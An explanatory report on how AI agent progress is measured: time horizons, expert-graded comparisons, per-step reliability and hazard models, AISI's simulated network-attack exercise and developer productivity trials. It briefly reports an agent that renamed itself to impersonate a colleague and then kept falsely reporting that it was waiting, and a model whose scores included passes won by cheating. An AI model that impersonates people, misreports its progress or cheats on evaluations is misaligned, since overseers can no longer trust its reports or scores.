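The time horizon and GDPval therefore capture different kinds of progress. If a new agent writes clearer, better organized code that passes the same tests as before, its time horizon doesn't change, but experts would prefer its code to the old agent's. If an agent becomes able to complete a month-long project, its time horizon can grow, provided the suite contains tasks that long. Its GDPval score might barely move, because most GDPval tasks take a day or less.

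In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily on longer ones. This fits METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for agents, whereas success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall with length. In principle, someone could fit a curve to GDPval's results and report the task length at which an agent wins half its comparisons. But if an agent wins most of its comparisons at every length, that figure would be longer than any task in GDPval.

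### When agents pass the experts who grade them

Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among GDPval's advantages. A win rate can't exceed 100%, of course, and disagreement between graders may stop it well before that. Suppose that one product in each pair really is better, that graders never declare ties, and that each grader independently identifies the better product with probability q. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement of 71% means:

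$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71, \qquad q \approx 0.82$$

An agent whose work was better than the expert's on every task would then win only 82% of its comparisons. GPT-5.5's 84.9% includes ties, but it is close enough to 82% to suggest that the best agents may already be near the limit of what this grading can detect. Taking the majority verdict of three such graders would raise the limit to about 92%.

The limit isn't fixed, because experts agree more often when one product is obviously better. If agents' work becomes much better than human experts' work in ways that graders can recognize, win rates will keep rising. But a grader who spends an hour or two reviewing a day's work may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar tax structure is clever or illegal, and may then judge by layout, as can happen with AI judges.

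Patwardhan and colleagues propose replacing the human reference with the work of increasingly strong models. This would keep the agents' scores distinguishable, much as GDPval-AA's ratings do, but the scores would no longer show how agents compare with people, and someone would still have to judge the work.

Rubrics avoid part of the problem, because a judge can check a figure without being able to calculate it. But a rubric contains only what its writer knew, so an agent that finds and corrects a mistake in the model answer loses the point. Experts who worked through a sample of APEX-Agents tasks found that about 10% had minor faults, such as those in the instructions or rubric, which Mercor then fixed. For some kinds of work, later events show whether the work was right, as when a sales forecast proves accurate or a court rejects an argument, though that can take months or years.

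## Counting steps, actions and running time

A program can measure an agent's run from its log, without help from human experts. The log gives the number of actions, the number of *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and the running time. An agent can run for a long time because it is slow or stuck, so a longer run does not necessarily indicate a more capable agent.

### Required length and actual length

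*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it. This number does not depend on which agent attempts the task. It also differs from context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent can complete a task with many steps in a short context if its harness keeps summarizing what has happened so far.

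Actions, tokens, running time and the time between human interventions all describe a particular run, and they don't always increase together. A run of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, can use more than 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run that was long by most of these counts but achieved nothing. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. Instead, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but the only things it changed outside the agent were the account name and the misdirected message it sent, both of which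 were mistakes.

An agent that fails repeatedly can take 80 actions to complete a task that requires 20, so a high action count can be a sign of weakness. A more promising measure of ability is the number of required steps an agent can complete before it is likely to fail.

### From accuracy per step to length

Suppose that an agent completes each step with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing N steps is p^N. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time follows from setting p^N to 0.5 and taking logarithms:

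$$N_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 98% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln p is approximately the negative of the error rate, so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Raising p from 98% to 99% halves the error rate and increases the length from 34 steps to 69, while raising p from 50% to 51% barely changes the length.

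Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that the length of task an agent can complete can keep doubling even as its accuracy improves by smaller and smaller amounts. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, an agent needs success rates per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points and the last requires two. A benchmark of short questions would therefore show progress slowing down, even though the agent could complete tasks twice as long each time.

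### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether success per step stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Every turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers told models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families to answer without reasoning first.

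All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. A model with a constant success rate of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

A long history can itself make a model less accurate, so the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. This is probably because language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so mistakes in the history make another mistake more likely.

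Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may matter less for most current agents, since they also reason before answering, but this part of the experiment covered only one family of models.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. For each model, the researchers searched for the largest number of additions it could complete with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the formula p^N = 0.8 to their results:

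| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied success rate per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

Each of these models would be expected to make between zero and two mistakes on a test of 1,000 separate additions, so their percent-correct scores would be nearly the same, even though their lengths differ by a factor of 18.

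Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran a larger test of the same idea, with nine models, four kinds of artificial task and 10,664 runs. The formula p^N described the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But its main assumption, that accuracy per step stays constant, was wrong. Within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

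One of the tasks was to follow a hidden chain of links, where each link appears only after the agent inspects the one before. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of two and four links, and on 87% of chains with eight. At a constant success rate per step, it would have completed about 76% of the 16-link chains (0.87²), but it completed 13%. Most of the nine models were small or old by late 2026, so the length at which they failed is weak evidence about current agents.

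The two experiments had conflicting results on whether a shorter history helps. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns protected non-reasoning models from their own mistakes, while Mittal found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Deleting old answers may help when the agent no longer needs them but hurt when they contain its working notes.

The formula also assumes that agents never recover from a mistake, though in many real tasks they can, for instance by rerunning a failed test and fixing the code. Wang and colleagues looked for such recoveries in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model labeled the runs. Because all of them had failed,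 the study can't show how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by using minutes of human time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of human work is the same however far it has got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the agent's 50% time horizon h becomes its half-life. The chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

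$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

Because this model has only one number to fit, it predicts that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, as in the table of step lengths. METR's logistic curve makes no such prediction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported that 50% horizons were generally four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant hazard implies about three times. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the factor was almost 11.

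In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. He had seen a reanalysis of METR's data that used a *Weibull curve*, which adds a shape k:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here, s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

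The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% point. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the two curves predict:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 97 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that no one really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

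### Why one curve can't reveal the hazard

If the hazard fell over time, an agent that got through the first hours of a long task without failing would be likely to finish it. But the curve would look the same if the hazard were constant within each task and the tasks differed in difficulty. For example, half of the tasks might be easy, with a 90% chance of success for each hour of human work, and half hard, with a 30% chance.

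| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Prediction if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 13% |

The column for all tasks shows a falling hazard because the agents that complete four-hour tasks are mostly working on easy ones, not because the hazard falls as an agent works. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it applies to time horizons in general. However precisely researchers measure a logistic or Weibull horizon curve, it can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

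Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. In the example, an agent that attempts each one-hour task twice succeeds both times on 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall, which is also its success rate on a single attempt at a two-hour task. The two rates always match when the hazard is constant, because two hours of work carry the same risk whether the agent spends them on one task or on two attempts at a shorter one. If the hazard fell within a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, and the agent would succeed more often on a two-hour task than on both one-hour attempts. If the hazard rose, it would succeed less often.

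Zhao's general formula for the chance that both attempts succeed, given a Weibull hazard within each task, is

$$P(\text{both succeed at length } t) = S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

where S is now the success rate for single attempts across all tasks. Zhao used it to estimate 1/k for each model from METR's published runs. A value above 1 means a falling hazard and a value below 1 means a rising one.

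The results do not support the idea that hazards fall. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. For the five leading models in the data for the original suite, the intervals lay entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only attempts made at different times. The results for the enlarged suite were less clear. Zhao could make the same comparison for five leading models, and three had intervals entirely below 1. When the analysis used all pairs of attempts but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 1.

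These estimates assume, among other things, that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, with the same mix of difficulty per hour. If longer tasks require harder kinds of thinking, agents would fail on them more often even if their hazard never rose during a run. To separate this explanation from a rising hazard, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths. The experiments with additions and chains did this, and their results suggest that the hazard rises during a run, but the tasks were artificial.

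### A task measured in steps and in hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a task, "The Last Ones", whose length is given in both steps and hours. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the results don't show what an agent could do against a well-protected one.

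In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16 steps, and never finished. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Before April, a score based only on finishing would have been zero for every model. Counting steps showed which ones got further.

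The step counts also allow a rough check of the p^N model. If each attempt ended at the first failed step and all steps were equally hard, an average of 22 steps would imply a success rate of 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of finishing. An average of 16 would imply 95.3% per step and a 22% chance. Both AI models finished less often than predicted, perhaps because some of the later steps are unusually hard, but with ten attempts each, the shortfall could be due to chance.

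After a failure, the agent can try again within the same attempt until it reaches its limit of 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. The average number of steps therefore depends partly on the token limit the tester sets.

The estimate of 20 hours applies to the whole exercise, so completing 16 of the 32 steps does not amount to ten hours of human work. The exercise is also of little use for estimating time horizons. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours on software tasks implies a success rate below 50% on a 20-hour task, which is consistent with no successes in ten attempts but also with three or four. AISI calculates its own time horizons from a separate set of shorter tasks, because it has only two of these network exercises. On the shorter tasks, it limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates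 are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

### How long agents run between interventions

Developers can also measure how long people let agents work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports this time per turn for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours during this period, but time horizons are measured in human working time.

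The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were also coming to trust the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks. Other changes can move the figure in the wrong direction. A faster model has shorter turns because it finishes the same work sooner, and the agent that waited for Alex Turner would have added 22 minutes of unattended work to the record.

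Counting interventions has similar problems. A fall could mean that the agent needs less help or that people have stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together these figures suggest that the agent needed less help, although Anthropic used Claude to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

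Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They were also more likely to let the agent act without needing approval for each step, so they seem to have watched its work and stepped in when something went wrong. A turn also ends when the agent asks a question, and Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that guesses instead of asking would have longer turns, but its users might be worse off.

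### Why step counts rarely transfer

A step count can be very informative within one environment, because every agent faces the same list of steps and a program can check each one. A company that runs the same workflow thousands of times can estimate the success rate of each step, find the steps where attempts usually fail, and predict the value of improving them.

The size of a step may be very different in another environment. AISI's 32 steps also form nine milestones, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses to score the same exercise. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which implies a success rate of 96.3% per step or 87.5% per milestone. For a new task of 100 steps, the first rate gives a 2% chance of success and the second gives almost none.

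Tools also change the count. An agent that can run code could do GPT-5's 2,176 additions with one short program, so a very long task would become a single action.

Even steps that look similar can differ in difficulty. Mittal gave the same models three tasks with equal numbers of simple operations. Success fell slowly when strong models had to keep track of a variable, faster when they had to update account balances, and fastest when they had to edit a short piece of text. A success rate measured on one of these tasks would have poorly predicted the rates on the others.

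Human time provides a common unit for such different tasks, so METR and AISI time people despite the expense. AISI acknowledges that human time is an inexact guide to which tasks are hard for agents.

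## Which measures still separate the strongest agents

The time horizon has no built-in maximum, whereas a percent-correct score stops at 100%. An agent that could do a month's work would have a horizon of a month. Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure partly to avoid saturation. But researchers must calculate a horizon from a finite set of tasks, and in early 2026 METR ran short of tasks that the best models couldn't do.

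### How METR's task suite ran out

Most of the tasks in METR's original measurements took contractors eight hours or less. At the end of January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

According to a METR employee's forum post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In the same article, METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

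In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos Preview was still the last model on the chart in October, when Nguyen and Fithian published their reanalysis.

### Why an open-ended scale needs hard tasks

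METR works out a horizon from the mixture of tasks an agent passes and fails. If the agent passes everything, the fitted curve never comes down to 50%, and any sufficiently long horizon fits the results. Long horizons become hard to tell apart well before that point. Suppose that the logit of success falls by 0.7 with each doubling of task length, and that the longest tasks in a suite are five tasks of 16 hours. The last column shows what would happen if researchers added five tasks of 128 hours:

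| True 50% horizon | Chance on a 16-hour task | Expected passes, five 16-hour tasks | Expected passes, five 128-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 64 hours | 80% | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 256 hours | 94% | 4.7 | 3.3 |

On the 16-hour tasks, the expected numbers of passes for agents with horizons of 64 and 256 hours differ by less than one, so luck can easily reverse their ranking. The longer tasks roughly double this difference.

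Short tasks can't make up for the missing long ones. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of its attempts at the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, according to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. For pass-or-fail results, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%, so the 82 short tasks together give about as much information as six tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of success.

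Because there are so few long tasks, the result can also depend heavily on scoring decisions. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider the figures robust. Longer tasks would probably have lowered the highest estimate, because Sol would have failed some of them even by cheating, but METR would still have had to decide how to score the passes it got by cheating.

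Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite was exhausted only at a 50% success rate and still had plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. The figures partly support him. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Together with its 50% horizon of 16 hours, that implies a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes, and METR has plenty of tasks of that length.

But measuring horizons at very high success rates requires many more tasks and very few faulty ones. The 80% horizon is more practical, but it would reach 16 hours after only two more doublings, which would take about seven months at the latest rate of growth. METR would then need longer tasks for the 80% horizon too.

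### Long tasks are hard to build and time

For long tasks, METR looks for coherent work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

Timing people on such tasks quickly becomes expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For 30 tasks of 40 hours each, that would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the 2,529 hours of human work behind the original suite. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the tasks have to be ten times as long after a year, and timing the same number of them costs ten times as much.

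In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, one commenter wrote that even the incomplete human timings for METR's existing tasks had taken several researcher-years. The commenter expects this work to get exponentially harder and its results less meaningful, partly because most jobs of more than 16 hours are not self-contained. Another reader noted that fewer people can complete the tasks as they get longer. The recorded times then come from increasingly skilled people, who probably work faster, so the hardest tasks may look shorter than they would be for a typical professional.

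A task that takes people weeks may still be easy for an agent. METR and Epoch developed MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents re-create existing software. In April, Epoch reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. A METR employee wrote that models seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode before it was finished, and that its tasks were less representative than hoped. Copying a finished program leaves few decisions about what to build, which probably helps the agent. If METR had extended its task suite mainly with such tasks, measured time horizons could have jumped to several weeks even if agents still couldn't do other work of that length.

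Researchers are therefore looking for cheaper ways to measure difficulty, such as calibrating AI judges that estimate how long a task would take a person, or using records of ordinary work. Many of the resulting measures would not be in human hours.

### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new measurements on 20 November. They had added tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

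These figures match the 42 hours and the 3.6-month doubling that Ho and colleagues' formula gave when applied to the ECI. The formula came from models with horizons of no more than a few hours, so it has held up surprisingly well. But the "working week" is a round figure, and the new suite relies heavily on guesses about how long people would take.

Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In the previous suite, 29% of the tasks lacked a valid measured time. A uniform error would not affect the rate of growth, but if people overestimate the times for only the new long tasks, growth looks faster than it is. For example, if the estimates for those tasks were twice the true times, one of the 3.3 doublings in a year would be an error, and the true doubling time would be 5.1 months.

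It isn't clear how large such errors are. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the old suite's confidence intervals by 14%, but you can't tell from that calculation whether people systematically misjudge how long week-long tasks take. Mercor found that estimates for APEX-Agents were about a quarter too high, but those tasks took less than two hours.

Changing the suite also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. For the January version, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that already had horizons. Some models were no longer available, the oldest needed major changes to the harness, and others were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests the January change did little to make the series less comparable. The November change is riskier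 because it adds open-ended work and much longer tasks at the same time.

The update also includes tasks that require judgment about AI research. In one of them, models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

METR's grades show some progress that a count of useful designs would have missed, since every model would have scored zero. A year ago, models were "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". But there are few tasks of this kind, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. A change of one or two grades also can't be converted into a growth rate, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are.

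### What it costs to extend each measure

Every measure can run out, though for different reasons:

| Measure | What exhausts it | How to extend it | Main cost | What breaks in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent-correct score | Agents solve nearly all the sound tasks | Build a harder benchmark | Writing tasks and checking them for faults | The new scores have their own scale |
| Time horizon | Too few tasks near the best agents' ability | Add longer tasks | Timing skilled people, or relying on estimates | Some old models can't be retested, and estimated times replace measured ones |
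| Head-to-head rating | Judges can't tell the best work apart | Set harder assignments or find better judges | Many new comparisons | Ratings change with the tasks, the judges and the competitors |
| Composite index | Too few component tests that the best models still fail | Add new benchmarks | Building the benchmarks and running models on them | Refitting or reweighting can change every score |
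| Money earned | Agents complete nearly all the projects | Buy new projects | Paying freelancers and evaluators | The mix of work and its prices change |
| Work judged against experts | Agents win nearly every comparison that graders can judge | Use longer tasks or stronger reference work | Experts' time for writing and grading | A 50% win rate has a new meaning |
| Required steps completed | Agents finish the whole sequence | Build a longer environment | Engineering, and computing for long runs | The new steps differ in size and difficulty |

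The measures also differ in when they need human work, which a table like this can't show. Once METR has timed people on a task, it can test any number of agents on it. It runs each agent six times per task and checks the runs for cheating, which typically takes at least one or two weeks. Measures that compare agents' work with experts' work need new human judgments for every agent. The first GDPval results required 1,980 comparisons per agent at more than an hour each, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. That is not much less than the time METR spent on timing people for its entire original suite. The Remote Labor Index took only about 140 hours per agent because its evaluators spent much less time on each judgment.

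AI judges remove most of this cost, but on the Remote Labor Index they accepted two to three times as much work as human evaluators did. The time horizon is therefore cheap to update while its existing tasks are still hard enough for the best agents, but adding longer tasks is expensive. Human-judged measures are expensive to update, but they don't need longer tasks every time agents improve.

A composite index costs little to calculate because it uses results that others have paid for, but it depends on them to keep building tests that the best models fail.

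### Where there is still range

Of the established measures, the Remote Labor Index has the most room. Its best published score was 15.8% in July 2026, so it could record large improvements before reaching its limit. It is also more precise at that level than the time horizon was for Mythos Preview. The two units are different, but both margins of error can be expressed in months of progress:

| | Time horizon of Mythos Preview | Remote Labor Index score of Claude Fable 5 |
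|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 8.5 to 55 hours | 12% to 21% |
| Width of the interval | 2.7 doublings | 0.67 logits |
| Recent pace | One doubling every 3.6 months | Two logits in eight months |
| Width in months of progress | About 10 | About 3 |

The comparison makes the Remote Labor Index look better than it should, because part of its rise came from more generous test conditions. If better models account for only half of the rise, its interval corresponds to about five months of progress. The time horizon's interval may also overstate the uncertainty about which model is better. A METR employee points out that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models similarly, so differences between models are generally significant. But this doesn't help much in comparing two models that both pass nearly all of the longest tasks.

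Success rates in records of work inside AI companies have similar room to rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These are gains of 1.0 and 1.3 logits, and both rates are still on the steep part of the logistic curve. Researchers also keep giving agents new work, which renews the supply of tasks.

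Such records are less suitable for ranking models. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement with a competitor's agent, and the mix of work can change from month to month. OpenAI found a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. If a team split its requests equally between these two jobs, the average would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to three-quarters of its requests, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agent.

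Composite indices can still tell the best models apart for now. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript about METR's assessment of Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's internal test scores put three unreleased models ahead of any the public has seen. The FrontierCS index also has room for higher scores, but it is imprecise.

How widely head-to-head ratings spread depends on the assignments. For example, AA-Briefcase still separates agents that tie on GDPval-AA. GDPval itself has little room left for higher scores, because the best win rates are close to the limit that disagreement among graders may impose. APEX-Agents doesn't have much room either, with a best score of 84.2%.

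Agents score near zero on some new tests, such as FrontierMath Erdős, so one lucky success can change the ranking, even though the tests seem to have almost their whole range left. Such a test becomes useful for ranking only when several agents can solve a fair number of the problems, and it may stay useful for only a few months if progress is fast.

Tasks that depend on judgment may continue to separate the strongest agents for longest. Developers have used reinforcement learning to improve models at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but the method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Tasks that are easy to check are therefore convenient for both benchmarks and training. METR's evaluation-design task avoids this problem, but someone has to read each design and decide whether it is good. As models improve, more of the designs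 will probably be close to METR's bar, so the verdicts will depend more on who the reader is.

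## Which measures predict usefulness

A measure can distinguish strong agents from weak ones and still poorly predict how much they help people. Kwa and colleagues began their paper on the time horizon by noting that the real-world meaning of benchmark results was unclear. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, pointed out that billions of people were still writing their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour and the best agent at the time could complete half of the tasks that take people about an hour.

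### Four kinds of usefulness

An agent can be useful because it saves a worker time, because people accept its work without redoing it, because it completes whole tasks alone, or because customers pay for it. The same work can be useful in one of these ways but not the others. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a report. With an agent, she spends half an hour on instructions, an hour checking the draft and another hour repairing it. She saves an hour and a half, but she couldn't accept the draft without repairs, and the agent didn't complete the task alone. If the vendor charges $5 for the run, it earns that amount whether or not the agent saves her time.

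The best agent depends on which outcome matters. An agent that writes rough drafts with obvious mistakes may save more time than one that finishes more tasks alone but makes errors that are hard to spot.

### What a proper test would need

*Predictive validity* is how well a measure forecasts an outcome outside the test. Testing it requires results for many models, an outcome measured outside the benchmarks, and a comparison of rival measures on the same data. No one seems to have published a study that meets all three conditions. Researchers have measured real outcomes for a few models and compared benchmarks with one another for many. METR says it is still studying the link between benchmark success and real-world impact.

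Correlations are imprecise when they are based on only a few models. If a measure has a correlation of 0.8 with time saved across ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95. With 30 models, it runs from 0.62 to 0.90. A study of ten models could easily rank a mediocre measure above a good one.

A second problem is that any measure that rises from year to year will correlate with usefulness, because newer models score higher on almost every test and people get better at using agents over time. A harder and more informative test of a measure is whether it predicts which of two models released in the same month will help people more. A company could run this test by randomly assigning models to its workers' tasks without telling the workers which model they had. If workers chose for themselves, they might give the hardest work to the best model and make it look worse than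 it is.

### Time saved: METR's trial with developers

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on time saved by AI tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average, listed 246 real tasks of roughly two hours each. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

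The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them are therefore weak evidence.

The time horizon fits this result better once it is converted from a newcomer's time to an expert's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which suggests it should have been some help with the trial's tasks, which took experts two hours. But horizons are measured in a newcomer's time, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same problems, so an hour of a newcomer's work is only 3 to 12 minutes of an expert's. The same agent might have saved a newcomer to these projects a good deal of time.

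In a follow-up study, newer models did speed developers up, but METR calls the method unreliable in the summary of its February 2026 update. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 5 of the 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI helps with, the study would measure no saving.

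Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Suppose that three tasks would take two hours each by hand, or six hours in total. If three agents work in parallel and each takes three hours, the developer finishes all three tasks in three hours. Timing each task separately would show a 50% slowdown, even though the total time halved. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data. It is changing the study design and considering alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

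Neither study compared enough models to show whether the ECI or the time horizon better predicts time saved. METR would have to repeat the experiment with many models to find out, but developers are increasingly reluctant to work without AI.

### Accepted code and finished software

METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by AI agents. After adjusting for the reviewers' strictness, METR found that they would have refused to merge about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. It measured strictness by mixing in human fixes that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers approved only 68% of those.

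If that proportion held for every agent, one that scored 80% on the tests would write acceptable code for about 40% of the tasks. The test score would be double the true rate, but it would still rank agents correctly. It would predict usefulness poorly if some agents wrote much messier code than others that passed the same tests. The study also did not let agents respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, so some rejected fixes may have needed only a few more minutes of work.

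More accepted code does not necessarily lead to more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

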